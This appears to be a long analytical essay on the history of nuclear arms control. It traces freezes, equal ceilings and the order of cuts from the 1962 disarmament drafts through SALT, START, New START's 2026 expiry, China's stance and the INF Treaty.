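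American officials also considered how their position would look to others. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the embassy in Moscow warned that the improved draft principles the Soviet Union produced in late July 1961 undercut the American argument that Soviet refusal was blocking negotiations. In its instructions, *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2*, the department said talks would help maintain a "posture of reasonableness". It added that an agreement on principles would be "a sham rather than reality" while Berlin was in crisis and the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons, but the United States signed one on September 20.

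Even if the drafts were propaganda, they were not necessarily empty. The Pentagon would not have fought over the meaning of "proportionate", or taken the question of linkage to the president, if it had been sure that nobody could ever hold the United States to the text. Each side also had a reason to fix the most obvious faults in its plan, because the plan had to withstand criticism from the eight neutral governments at Geneva. Gromyko's umbrella may have been partly for show, but it dealt with the problem of the middle stages better than anything in the March draft.

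Neither draft treaty came close to being signed, and the negotiators of later agreements gave up on total disarmament. Those agreements still strongly resemble the 1962 drafts in their opening inventories, dated stages, and simultaneous cuts to several kinds of weapon. Direct borrowing is hard to prove, because the later negotiators may have arrived at some of these devices independently. The clause that McCloy dropped in September 1961, on verifying the weapons each side kept, also returned in the START treaty of 1991, under which Soviet and American inspectors checked retained missiles as well as those due to be destroyed.

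## Freezing arsenals first: SALT I and the nuclear freeze of the 1980s

The 1962 drafts were meant to settle the whole course of disarmament before anyone scrapped a missile. A freeze requires much less agreement because it halts further growth and leaves existing weapons in place. The two sides need not agree on where reductions will end, or even on whether there will be any, and neither has to give up a weapon first. They can stop adding weapons on the same day, so their arsenals will be no larger if they later negotiate reductions.

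The drawback of a freeze is that it preserves any inequality that exists when it starts. In 1964 the United States formally proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear vehicles. The Soviet Union refused because this would lock it into inferiority, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a history and analysis from the mid-1980s. In 1982, when the Soviet Union was supposedly ahead, Ronald Reagan refused a freeze for the same reason.

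Current totals are only part of the calculation, though. Suppose again that side A has 100 weapons and side B has 60. If A is building 2 a year and B is building 12, B will lead by 120 to 110 in five years, and a freeze today saves A from being overtaken. If A is building 12 a year and B only 2, A's lead will grow from 40 to 90, and the same freeze helps B. Compared with no agreement, a freeze lasting $T$ years changes A's lead by

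$$(g_B - g_A)\,T,$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the numbers each side would otherwise have added per year. The side that gains is the one that would have lost ground, whether or not it is ahead now. Since one side's gain here is the other's loss, both will accept a freeze only if they disagree about the future, care about different weapons, or value the halt itself.

### The freeze Washington turned down in 1969

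American officials made a version of this calculation before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed "Stop Where We Are", a halt to strategic deployments and construction and to tests of new missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record the discussion that June. Smith's paper estimated that 79 percent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze, compared with 44 percent with no agreement. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, remarked that a proposal that so clearly favored the United States might be hard to negotiate.

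Participants at the meeting also disagreed over whether a total freeze is easier to police. The CIA's representative thought it was, because any construction or testing would be grounds for suspicion. Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff pointed out that a country that had stopped all its own programmes could not respond to suspicious activity without breaking the agreement. It would find violations more easily but have more reason to worry about each one.

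The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected most to freezing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The United States was already testing them and the Soviet Union was not. In July Smith suggested that both sides suspend these tests if the Soviet Union started no new missile launchers. Wheeler (1969), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, replied that the United States should offer only a halt in its own construction in exchange for a halt in Soviet construction. This would have changed little for Washington, which had no plans to build more land-based missiles. He also warned that the Soviet Union would finish some 300 launchers already under construction and then have a reason to drag out the talks, because it would already have much of what it wanted without a treaty.

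President Nixon rejected limits on the American MIRV programme, and the talks produced a narrower freeze.

### Fewer launchers for the United States

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (Aerospace Corporation copy, 2021) barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July. Each side could add launchers on submarines, up to a ceiling, but only if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers, beginning when the replacement submarine started its sea trials. The agreement was to last five years.

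| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Total missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 on 44 submarines | 950 on 62 submarines |
| Heavy bombers in 1973, not limited | 550, including 110 in storage | 140 |
| Missile launchers and bombers together | 2,260 | 2,498 |

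Under the replacement rule, moving missiles from land to sea left each side's missile total unchanged. The United States had 73 percent as many missile launchers as the Soviet Union, or about 90 percent as many launchers if bombers are included.

The agreement also avoided most of the quarrel over inspection. Its articles give no figure for land-based missiles and only forbid new launchers, so neither government had to declare how many silos it had, and the 1,618 is an American estimate. Each side would check the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, and both promised not to interfere. The freeze covered only what they could observe this way, which included silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. Wheeler had written in 1969 that there was little prospect of finding out how many deployed missiles carried MIRVs.

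The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the summit, explained why Washington could accept the smaller number. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that pace, in five years it would have 80 to 85 modern submarines carrying more than 1,000 missiles, while the United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978. The notes advised officials to compare the agreement with what would happen without it, because the agreement would interrupt Soviet programmes but not American ones.

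The most important of those American programmes was the MIRV, which a freeze on launchers allowed because it added warheads to existing missiles. According to the notes, warheads on the land-based Minuteman force were expected to rise from about 1,100 to 2,100, with three on about 550 of the 1,000 missiles and one on each of the rest. The new Poseidon submarine missile could carry ten.

SALT I left out bombers partly because the two sides could not agree on which weapons were strategic. The Soviet Union wanted to count every American aircraft that could reach its territory, including those based in Europe, but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. It also claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did, but Washington rejected this claim. The agreement neither limited nor officially recognised the advantage America had from allied forces and bases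 near the Soviet Union.

Moscow had its own reason to sign, because the American anti-missile programme worried it. Kissinger told the National Security Council in March 1973 that the United States had got the agreement only because it had an active programme, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. The freeze on launchers helped the United States and the ABM Treaty limited the American programme, so each side could regard both agreements together as worth having.

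### What grew under the freeze

James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, told the same meeting that the Soviet Union was testing three new ICBMs. It had flown two of them for the first time after signing the agreement. Soviet land-based missiles already had four times the throw weight, or payload capacity, of American ones. Schlesinger thought the Soviet Union would most likely end up putting twelve warheads on each large missile and three on each small one, and would have many of them by the early 1980s.

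The agreement allowed modernisation as long as silos did not grow "significantly", which the negotiators took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. This limit was looser than it sounds, because a silo 15 percent wider and deeper has about 50 percent more volume. The United States also wanted a common definition of a heavy missile but did not get one, so it could only state its own and hope that the Soviet Union would respect it.

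In March 1973 the Soviet Union had still not tested a MIRV. Kissinger thought there was perhaps a year and a half to prevent testing, which would make a ban impossible to verify. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said a one-year halt would hurt the Soviet Union more, because it had more new weapons in testing. William Rogers, the secretary of state, expected Moscow to demand that it alone go on testing, since the Americans were ahead. The question of who should stop first had no obvious answer, because a simultaneous halt would have left the United States with working MIRVs and the Soviet Union with none.

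The Soviet Union began its tests that August and deployed MIRVs within about two years. Kissinger had told the meeting that refusing to limit the American programme in 1969 was "a very wise decision". I find that hard to accept given Schlesinger's forecast. The refusal gave the United States a lead of several years, but in a technology that stood to help the Soviet Union more because its missiles were bigger.

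### Jackson's demand for equal numbers

Critics attacked the unequal numbers while Congress was considering the agreement. In testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), one witness called the administration's case "promissory" because it defended an unequal agreement by pointing to better ones that might follow. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted détente, said that "you cannot freeze technology" and that technology could not replace numbers in a permanent treaty, according to a newspaper editorial in the Congressional Record (1972).

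Jackson's amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". Jackson did not try to defeat the agreement itself. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's record of Senate vote 824 (1972). Michael Krepon argues in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that few senators could object to such wording, and that it let Jackson set himself up as the judge of the next treaty.

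Jackson's definition of equality changed during the debate. On 3 August he asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. Later that month he wanted equal numbers of launchers, with an allowance for throw weight, and in September he included bombers. None of these versions counted the shorter-range American aircraft in Europe. According to a paper from the Gerald Ford presidential library, whenever Washington proposed equal totals, Moscow objected because of those aircraft.

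In 1974 the two governments discussed extending the freeze by two or three years, with the United States allowed more MIRVed missiles to make up for having fewer launchers. According to a press briefing in the Ford Library's collection, they had trouble working out how many extra MIRVed missiles would offset the gap in launchers. They turned instead to equal totals, which became the basis of SALT II.

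### Brezhnev's moratorium in Europe

Brezhnev's proposed freezes in Europe would much more clearly have favored one side. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles), according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). The deployment was partly a response to the SS-20, a new mobile Soviet missile. Before the decision, Brezhnev had offered to stop at 120 SS-20s if NATO turned down the American missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In February 1981 he called for both sides to halt new medium-range deployments in Europe during negotiations, and on 16 March 1982 he announced that the Soviet Union had halted its deployments in the European part of the country.

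The White House replied the same day that the offer was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium" (Reagan Library, 1982). It depended on NATO calling off its preparations, and it left the Soviet Union free to deploy SS-20s east of the Urals, from where they could still hit Western Europe. Critics of a freeze counted some 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles able to strike American allies, and no comparable American ones. A halt would have preserved that imbalance and cancelled the 572 missiles meant to change it. Even if one gave more weight to American aircraft in Europe, the halt would still have stopped NATO's plans, not the Soviet Union's. Both sides gave up their missiles only under the INF Treaty of 1987, after NATO had begun its deployment.

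### The American freeze campaign

The American freeze campaign began with a proposal by Randall Forsberg, who ran a small research institute in Massachusetts. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Wittner, recounts that she told peace groups in 1979 that most Americans would support them if they asked both superpowers, not just their own, to stop the arms race. Her 1980 "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. It also proposed to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Each side could repair its existing weapons or replace them with the same type, but could not improve them. The freeze would have closed the loophole of 1972, since new warheads would count as violations even on old missiles.

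Voters in western Massachusetts were the first to approve the freeze proposal, in November 1980. Two years later it was on 28 state and local ballots and won 25 of them, and a poll in April 1982 put support for a verifiable freeze by both sides at 74 percent. In Congress, the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202 in August 1982, then passed a heavily amended one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 to 40 that October. None of these votes would have bound the president.

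Reagan said on 31 March 1982 that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". In May, a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1982) added that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages and remove the Soviet incentive to agree to reductions. Reagan backed a rival resolution, sponsored by Jackson and Senator John Warner, that reversed the order by putting cuts first and then a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". The Congressional Research Service (1982) saw the basic disagreement between the two resolutions as whether the superpowers were already roughly equal.

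The freeze movement said they were. The force comparisons in the National Academies study support neither side completely:

| Measure in the early 1980s | Which side had more |
|---|---|
| Strategic missiles, and warheads on land-based ones | Soviet Union |
| Total strategic warheads | United States |
| Intercontinental bombers and their payload | United States |
| Intermediate-range missiles in Europe | Soviet Union, by about 600 to 0 |
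| Nuclear warheads of all kinds | 20,000 to 30,000 on each side |

Reagan's general claim of Soviet superiority was too strong, since even his supporters conceded the American lead in strategic warheads. But he was right that Soviet land-based missiles threatened American silos and that the imbalance in European missiles was large. Forsberg's supporters answered that most of these differences were unimportant because each country could destroy the other many times over.

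The better argument against the freeze was about timing. The Soviet Union had deployed three new types of ICBM in the previous decade, while the American replies, including the MX and Trident II missiles and the B-1 bomber, had not yet been deployed. A freeze in 1982 would have come after the Soviet Union had modernized its arsenal and before the United States had, the reverse of the situation in 1972. The freeze also left out air defenses and anti-submarine weapons, so the Soviet Union could have kept improving its defenses against American bombers that could not be upgraded. The House added those defenses to its 1983 resolution, which made a freeze harder to negotiate and verify.

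Forsberg's supporters also answered the point about timing. They expected the Soviet Union to match the new American weapons, which would leave both sides with more missiles able to destroy the other's silos and more reason to fire first in a crisis. The Soviet Union had already matched American MIRVs, and by 1982 the administration was citing the Soviet ones as a main reason for building the MX.

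### Who gains, and whether cuts follow

A freeze tends to favor the leader when the follower is catching up, and the follower when the leader is about to pull away. It favors neither when the two sides' stocks and plans are about equal, or when each side's losses in one kind of weapon offset its gains in another. The SALT I package came close to the second case. A broader freeze makes it harder for either side to move the competition elsewhere, but it also stops more programmes that somebody considers essential.

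Events after 1972 give some support to Reagan's claim that a freeze removes the incentive to cut. In the next round of talks, the Soviet delegation proposed making the Interim Agreement permanent, which would have preserved the larger Soviet numbers. The United States had tried to prevent this by limiting the agreement to five years and formally warning that it might leave the ABM Treaty if no fuller agreement followed in that time. The freeze expired in October 1977 without a successor, but both governments kept observing it, and the United States did not leave the ABM Treaty until 2002. In 1983 the House tried a similar safeguard, voting that a freeze should end if reductions did not follow within a set period.

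SALT I led to further negotiations, but the first treaty they produced, SALT II, never entered into force, and strategic arsenals did not shrink substantially until START in the 1990s. The freeze proposed in the 1980s never began, but the campaign for it may have hurried Reagan towards talks on reductions, which he announced on 31 May 1982, less than three months after the freeze resolutions reached Congress. Some supporters of the SALT treaties had backed the freeze to push him towards such talks, though they doubted that anyone could negotiate the freeze itself.

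## Unequal cuts to equal ceilings: from SALT II to START

Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal totals at Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974, two years after Jackson's amendment. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, which Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador that December, allows each side 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, counting ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers. No more than 1,320 of the missiles could carry MIRVs. Each government could choose its own mix within those totals, but neither could build new launchers for land-based missiles.

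Moscow dropped its demand to count American aircraft in Europe and left British and French nuclear forces out of the totals. Washington wanted a limit on the largest Soviet missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford offered to ban American bombers from carrying missiles with a range of over 3,000 kilometres if Brezhnev would put MIRVs on no more than 200 heavy missiles. Brezhnev objected that this violated the principle of equal security, and the aide-mémoire has no such limit.

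### SALT II and the Soviet Union's earlier cuts

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, kept the ceiling of 2,400 and added a lower one of 2,250 from the start of 1981. The two governments also declared their holdings, which SALT I had not required for land-based missiles. The declarations, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), show what each ceiling would have meant:

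| June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Cut needed to reach 2,400 | 0 | 104 |
| Further cut needed to reach 2,250 | 33 | 150 |

Under SALT II, the Soviet Union would have dismantled 254 launchers and bombers and the United States 33. The Soviet Union would also have started first, because its dismantling down to 2,400 had to begin on the day the treaty entered into force and finish within three months for bombers, four for ICBM launchers and six for submarine launchers. During that time the United States could have added 117 delivery vehicles. Both sides would have made their cuts to 2,250 during 1981. The treaty counted weapons in storage, so the United States could probably have met its whole quota by scrapping mothballed bombers.

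A common ceiling therefore determines who disarms first without the treaty having to name a side. The side with more weapons must cut as soon as the ceiling drops below its holdings, while the other side can wait. Moscow could accept this in 1979 partly because the first cut was only 4 percent of its force. The ceiling on missile launchers with MIRVs was above both sides' holdings, 1,046 for the United States and 752 for the Soviet Union, so both could go on adding them.

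SALT II did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber because the two governments disagreed over whether it could strike the United States. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written statement about the aircraft and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of those commitments.

The lower ceiling never took effect. On 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Both governments said they would broadly respect the unratified treaty. Ronald Reagan ended US observance of it in 1986, citing Soviet violations that included a second new type of ICBM, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

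### START I's three phases

SALT II would have cut launchers, but one launcher could hold a missile with ten warheads. START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, limited both launchers and warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives three sets of ceilings, two interim and one final, due 36, 60 and 84 months after entry into force. The opening figures below come from the memorandum in which the two sides declared their forces as of September 1990.

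| | Deployed missiles and bombers | All counted warheads | Warheads on ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990 | 2,246 | 10,563 | 8,210 |
| Soviet Union, 1990 | 2,500 | 10,271 | 9,416 |
| Ceiling after phase 1 (December 1997) | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| Ceiling after phase 2 (December 1999) | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| Ceiling after phase 3 (December 2001) | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

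Which side had to cut more depends on what is counted. The Soviet Union had to remove 900 missiles and bombers against 646 for the United States, and 4,516 missile warheads against 3,310. But the United States had to remove slightly more warheads overall, 4,563 against 4,271. Each government could therefore tell its critics, correctly by at least one of these measures, that the other was giving up more.

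The early cuts were less even than the final ones. To meet the first ceiling on missile warheads, the Soviet Union had to remove 1,366 and the United States only 160. The final phase was the steepest for both, lowering the overall warhead ceiling by 1,950 in two years, compared with 1,200 in the phase before. This delayed the hardest cuts until inspectors had several years of experience, but it also let each side keep most of its force until late in the schedule.

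START I also omitted the transition condition of 1961. Phase 2 followed phase 1 on a fixed schedule, without anyone having to certify phase 1 first. A government that suspected cheating could raise the issue in a joint commission or, ultimately, withdraw from the treaty.

Several limits were equal on paper but affected only one side. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* notes that each country could keep 154 heavy ICBMs with 1,540 warheads, but only the Soviet Union had any. Ford had failed to get this kind of limit at Vladivostok. According to the official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), the Soviet Union promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 launchers for these SS-18 missiles every year for seven years, reducing the number from 308 to 154. The 3,600-tonne cap on total throw weight would cut the Soviet total by almost half, while the American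 total of about 2,360 tonnes could have grown.

The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four joined the treaty, but it entered into force only on 5 December 1994, once Ukraine had agreed to give up nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow had been retiring old missiles in the meantime, so reaching the first ceilings required smaller cuts than it would have from 1990 levels. The parties completed the reductions in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By then the American count was about 5,950 warheads and the Russian count about 5,500, on fewer than 1,300 missiles and bombers each.

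### Counting rules and the bomber discount

Those totals come from counting rules, because neither side could look inside every missile. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. The 1990 memorandum listed the number for existing types. For a new type, the number was at least the most warheads released in any one flight test, with simulated releases counted as well. If a new missile released six warheads and simulated two more releases in one test, every missile of its type counted as carrying eight. This prevented a government from declaring fewer warheads than it had tested.

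A missile could also carry fewer warheads than its type allowed. Each side could take up to 1,250 warheads off its count this way, a practice known as downloading. Because the empty places could be refilled in a crisis, the treaty required the owner to destroy the warhead platform and fit a new one for deeper reductions and for every downloaded Minuteman III.

START counted many bombers as carrying far fewer warheads than they could. Negotiators considered bombers less threatening than missiles because they take hours to arrive and must get past air defenses, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty allowed it to carry 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight and could carry 16. A bomber armed only with bombs or short-range missiles counted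 as one warhead, however many it carried.

Suppose two sides accept a ceiling of 5,000 warheads. Side A relies more on bombers and side B more on missiles, and every bomber carries 16 bombs.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on missiles | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Bombers | 200 | 50 |
| Weapons actually carried | 7,200 | 6,800 |
| Cut needed if every weapon counts | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| Warheads under START I's rule | 4,200 | 6,050 |
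| Cut needed under START I's rule | 0 | 1,050 |

If every weapon counts, A has to cut more than B. Under the bomber rule, A cuts nothing and could add 800 missile warheads, while B has to give up more than a thousand. The real effect was smaller but in the same direction, because the United States declared 574 heavy bombers in 1990 and the Soviet Union declared 162.

The limits covered deployed strategic weapons but not stored warheads or shorter-range nuclear weapons. The two governments dealt with cruise missiles on ships and submarines in separate declarations. Each side had to eliminate launchers but could store the warheads instead of destroying them.

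### Why START II never took effect

Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, nearly two years before START I entered into force. It had two phases. By START I's final deadline, each side would have between 3,800 and 4,250 warheads, with no more than 1,200 on land-based missiles with MIRVs. By 1 January 2003, the total would fall to between 3,000 and 3,500, land-based missiles could carry only one warhead each, and all heavy missiles would be eliminated.

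Both sides again had the same ceiling, but the ban on land-based MIRVs applied to the core of the Russian force, while American strength lay in submarine missiles, which could still carry multiple warheads. Russian critics complained that their country would have to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles just to reach the permitted number, at a time when it could hardly pay its soldiers. The United States could make much of its required reduction by downloading, or removing warheads from missiles it kept, and those missiles would still have room for more warheads. In 1997 the two governments moved the deadlines back to the end of 2004 and the end of 2007, which spread the cost over more years but did not change the ban.

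The US Senate approved the original START II treaty in January 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000, and made its entry into force depend on Senate approval of the new deadlines and of related agreements on missile defense. The Senate never voted on them. The 1972 deal had tied limits on offensive missiles to limits on defenses. The United States broke that link when it left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it.

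The two presidents had by then signed the Moscow Treaty, which set a limit of 2,200 deployed warheads for the end of 2012, with no interim ceilings. It relied on START I's inspections, and the United States kept most of the delivery vehicles it had planned to keep under START II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*.

### After New START

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, set a single deadline, seven years after it entered into force. From February 2018 it capped each side at 1,550 counted warheads, 74 percent below START I's 6,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

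No treaty now limits American or Russian strategic forces. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification, if Washington did the same. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed a six-month understanding, which the United States did not confirm. On the day New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them.

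Russia's statement is a conditional, one-sided promise, and without inspections outsiders cannot confirm that Moscow is keeping it. Even in 2024 the American government thought Russia might have briefly gone slightly over the warhead limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States has made no matching promise. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said that Washington was not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed it was ready to put stored ones back on missiles (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). START I's rules on downloading had tried to restrict this room for extra warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator for New START, warned the Senate that Russia could win a race to add warheads.

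Talks on a replacement have not begun. The Kremlin said in September that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Three weeks later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming dialogue (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Рябков*).

### China's place in the order

The main new dispute over who disarms first concerns China. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said on 6 February that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and that the United States and Russia had "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. Outside estimates for 2025 put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, the American military stockpile at roughly 3,700 and the Russian one at roughly 4,300. An equal-percentage cut would keep China at about a sixth of the American level.

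The American case rests more on the growth of China's stockpile than on its present size. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that any new arrangement had to address its "breakout growth". The Pentagon has projected more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030. If Washington and Moscow made deep cuts over a decade and China kept building, the United States could end the schedule facing two rivals with arsenals about as large as its own. DiNanno argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, according to Briefly's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms*. Trump, however, said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

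China has the stronger argument about who should reduce first, since no common ceiling near present American levels would require it to destroy anything. That does not explain why its arsenal should be free to grow in the meantime. China has also been vague about when it would reduce. In 1982 it told the UN that all nuclear states should do so once the superpowers had stopped testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. The superpowers have since cut by far more than half, though they have never stopped improving the weapons they kept. China no longer offers that figure.

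A ceiling above China's current holdings would limit the growth of its arsenal without requiring cuts. But China would probably have to declare its weapons and admit inspectors, accepting the exposure that Khrushchev feared for his small missile force in 1961.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). In their joint declaration, the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not mention negotiating reductions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

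## The INF Treaty's two-phase elimination of missiles

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, committing the United States and the Soviet Union to give up an entire class of missile. At the ceremony Reagan said that, unlike earlier treaties, it "didn't simply codify the status quo", as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. START I, which followed four years later, lowered the limits on strategic weapons but left thousands of them in place.

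The treaty gave both sides three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more than twice as many to destroy as the United States, according to the inspection figures in Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

| Missiles in mid-1988 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (over 1,000 km), ballistic | 809 | 234 |
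| Intermediate-range, cruise | 80 | 443 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |
| Warheads that the intermediate-range missiles could carry | 2,117 | 677 |

The Soviet lead was larger in warheads than in missiles because each of the 654 SS-20s carried three warheads, while every other intermediate-range missile on either side carried one. The warhead total excludes the 80 Soviet cruise missiles, which had never entered service.

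### From the zero option to the treaty

When formal talks began in November 1981, the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe. Reagan offered to cancel the 572 missiles that NATO planned to deploy from 1983 if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Moscow would have destroyed existing missiles in exchange for planned ones. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) write in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that most analysts thought this "zero option" had no chance of success, and that some of its advocates in Washington seemed to like it for that reason.

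The Soviet Union replied with its own phased schedule, limiting each side to 600 medium-range missiles and aircraft in or intended for Europe by 1985, and 300 by 1990. The ceilings were equal but heavily favoured the Soviet Union, because the proposal counted British and French forces on the American side. It would have blocked the new American missiles and forced cuts in American aircraft as well.

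The two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, tried a compromise in mid-1982 during what became known as the "walk in the woods". Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe. An American launcher held four cruise missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so the United States would have had 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225. In return, the United States would have given up the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could reach its target much faster than a cruise missile. The office of the US secretary of defense objected to giving up American ballistic missiles while the Soviet Union kept its own, and Moscow did not support the compromise either.

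By autumn 1983 Washington was proposing a limit of 420 warheads worldwide for each side. The Soviet Union offered "equal reductions", under which it would remove 572 warheads if the United States cancelled its 572 missiles. That would have left the Soviet Union with its remaining warheads and the United States with none. Soviet negotiators walked out that November as the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany.

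Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. In October he dropped the demand for compensation for British and French weapons. According to the State Department's narrative in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987), the United States offered in February 1986 to reach zero in steps. Each side would first cut to 140 launchers in Europe, with proportionate cuts in Asia. In 1988 both would halve what remained, and they would eliminate the rest by the end of 1989.

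At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. Gorbachev tied the deal to limits on American missile defense, which Reagan refused, and did not offer a separate agreement until February 1987. The 100 Soviet warheads would have been in Asia. Japanese officials objected to remaining under threat while Europe benefited, and the missiles were mobile enough to be moved back to Europe. In July Gorbachev agreed to give up the 100 warheads and to eliminate shorter-range missiles too.

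West Germany had 72 shorter-range Pershing IAs of its own, which the Soviet Union also wanted eliminated. The United States insisted that the treaty cover only the two superpowers. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap the missiles once the United States and the Soviet Union had scrapped theirs, and the treaty did not mention his promise.

### Why the Soviet Union accepted unequal cuts

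Setting the equal ceiling at zero let the negotiators avoid some disputes that any other number would have caused, such as how many slow cruise missiles offset a fast Pershing II and how many SS-20s could stay in Asia.

The two arsenals also threatened different targets. SS-20s could strike American allies but no part of the United States except Alaska. Pershing IIs in West Germany could strike the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders feared a sudden attack on their command posts. The Soviet side put the Pershing II's range at about 2,400 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow, while the Americans said it was no more than 1,800. By giving up the missiles covered by the treaty, the Soviet Union removed the Pershing II threat, and it could still hit targets in Europe and Asia with its strategic missiles.

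The United States could also do without its missiles. Anderson and Nelson (2019) argue in *The INF Treaty* that Washington deployed them to reassure its European allies, and that American commanders were already generally satisfied with the nuclear forces they had. A former defense official recalled never hearing anyone discuss specific targets for the missiles beyond "Soviet territory". The missiles cost about $10 billion. But some Western analysts worried that removing them would weaken the link between Europe's defense and America's strategic forces.

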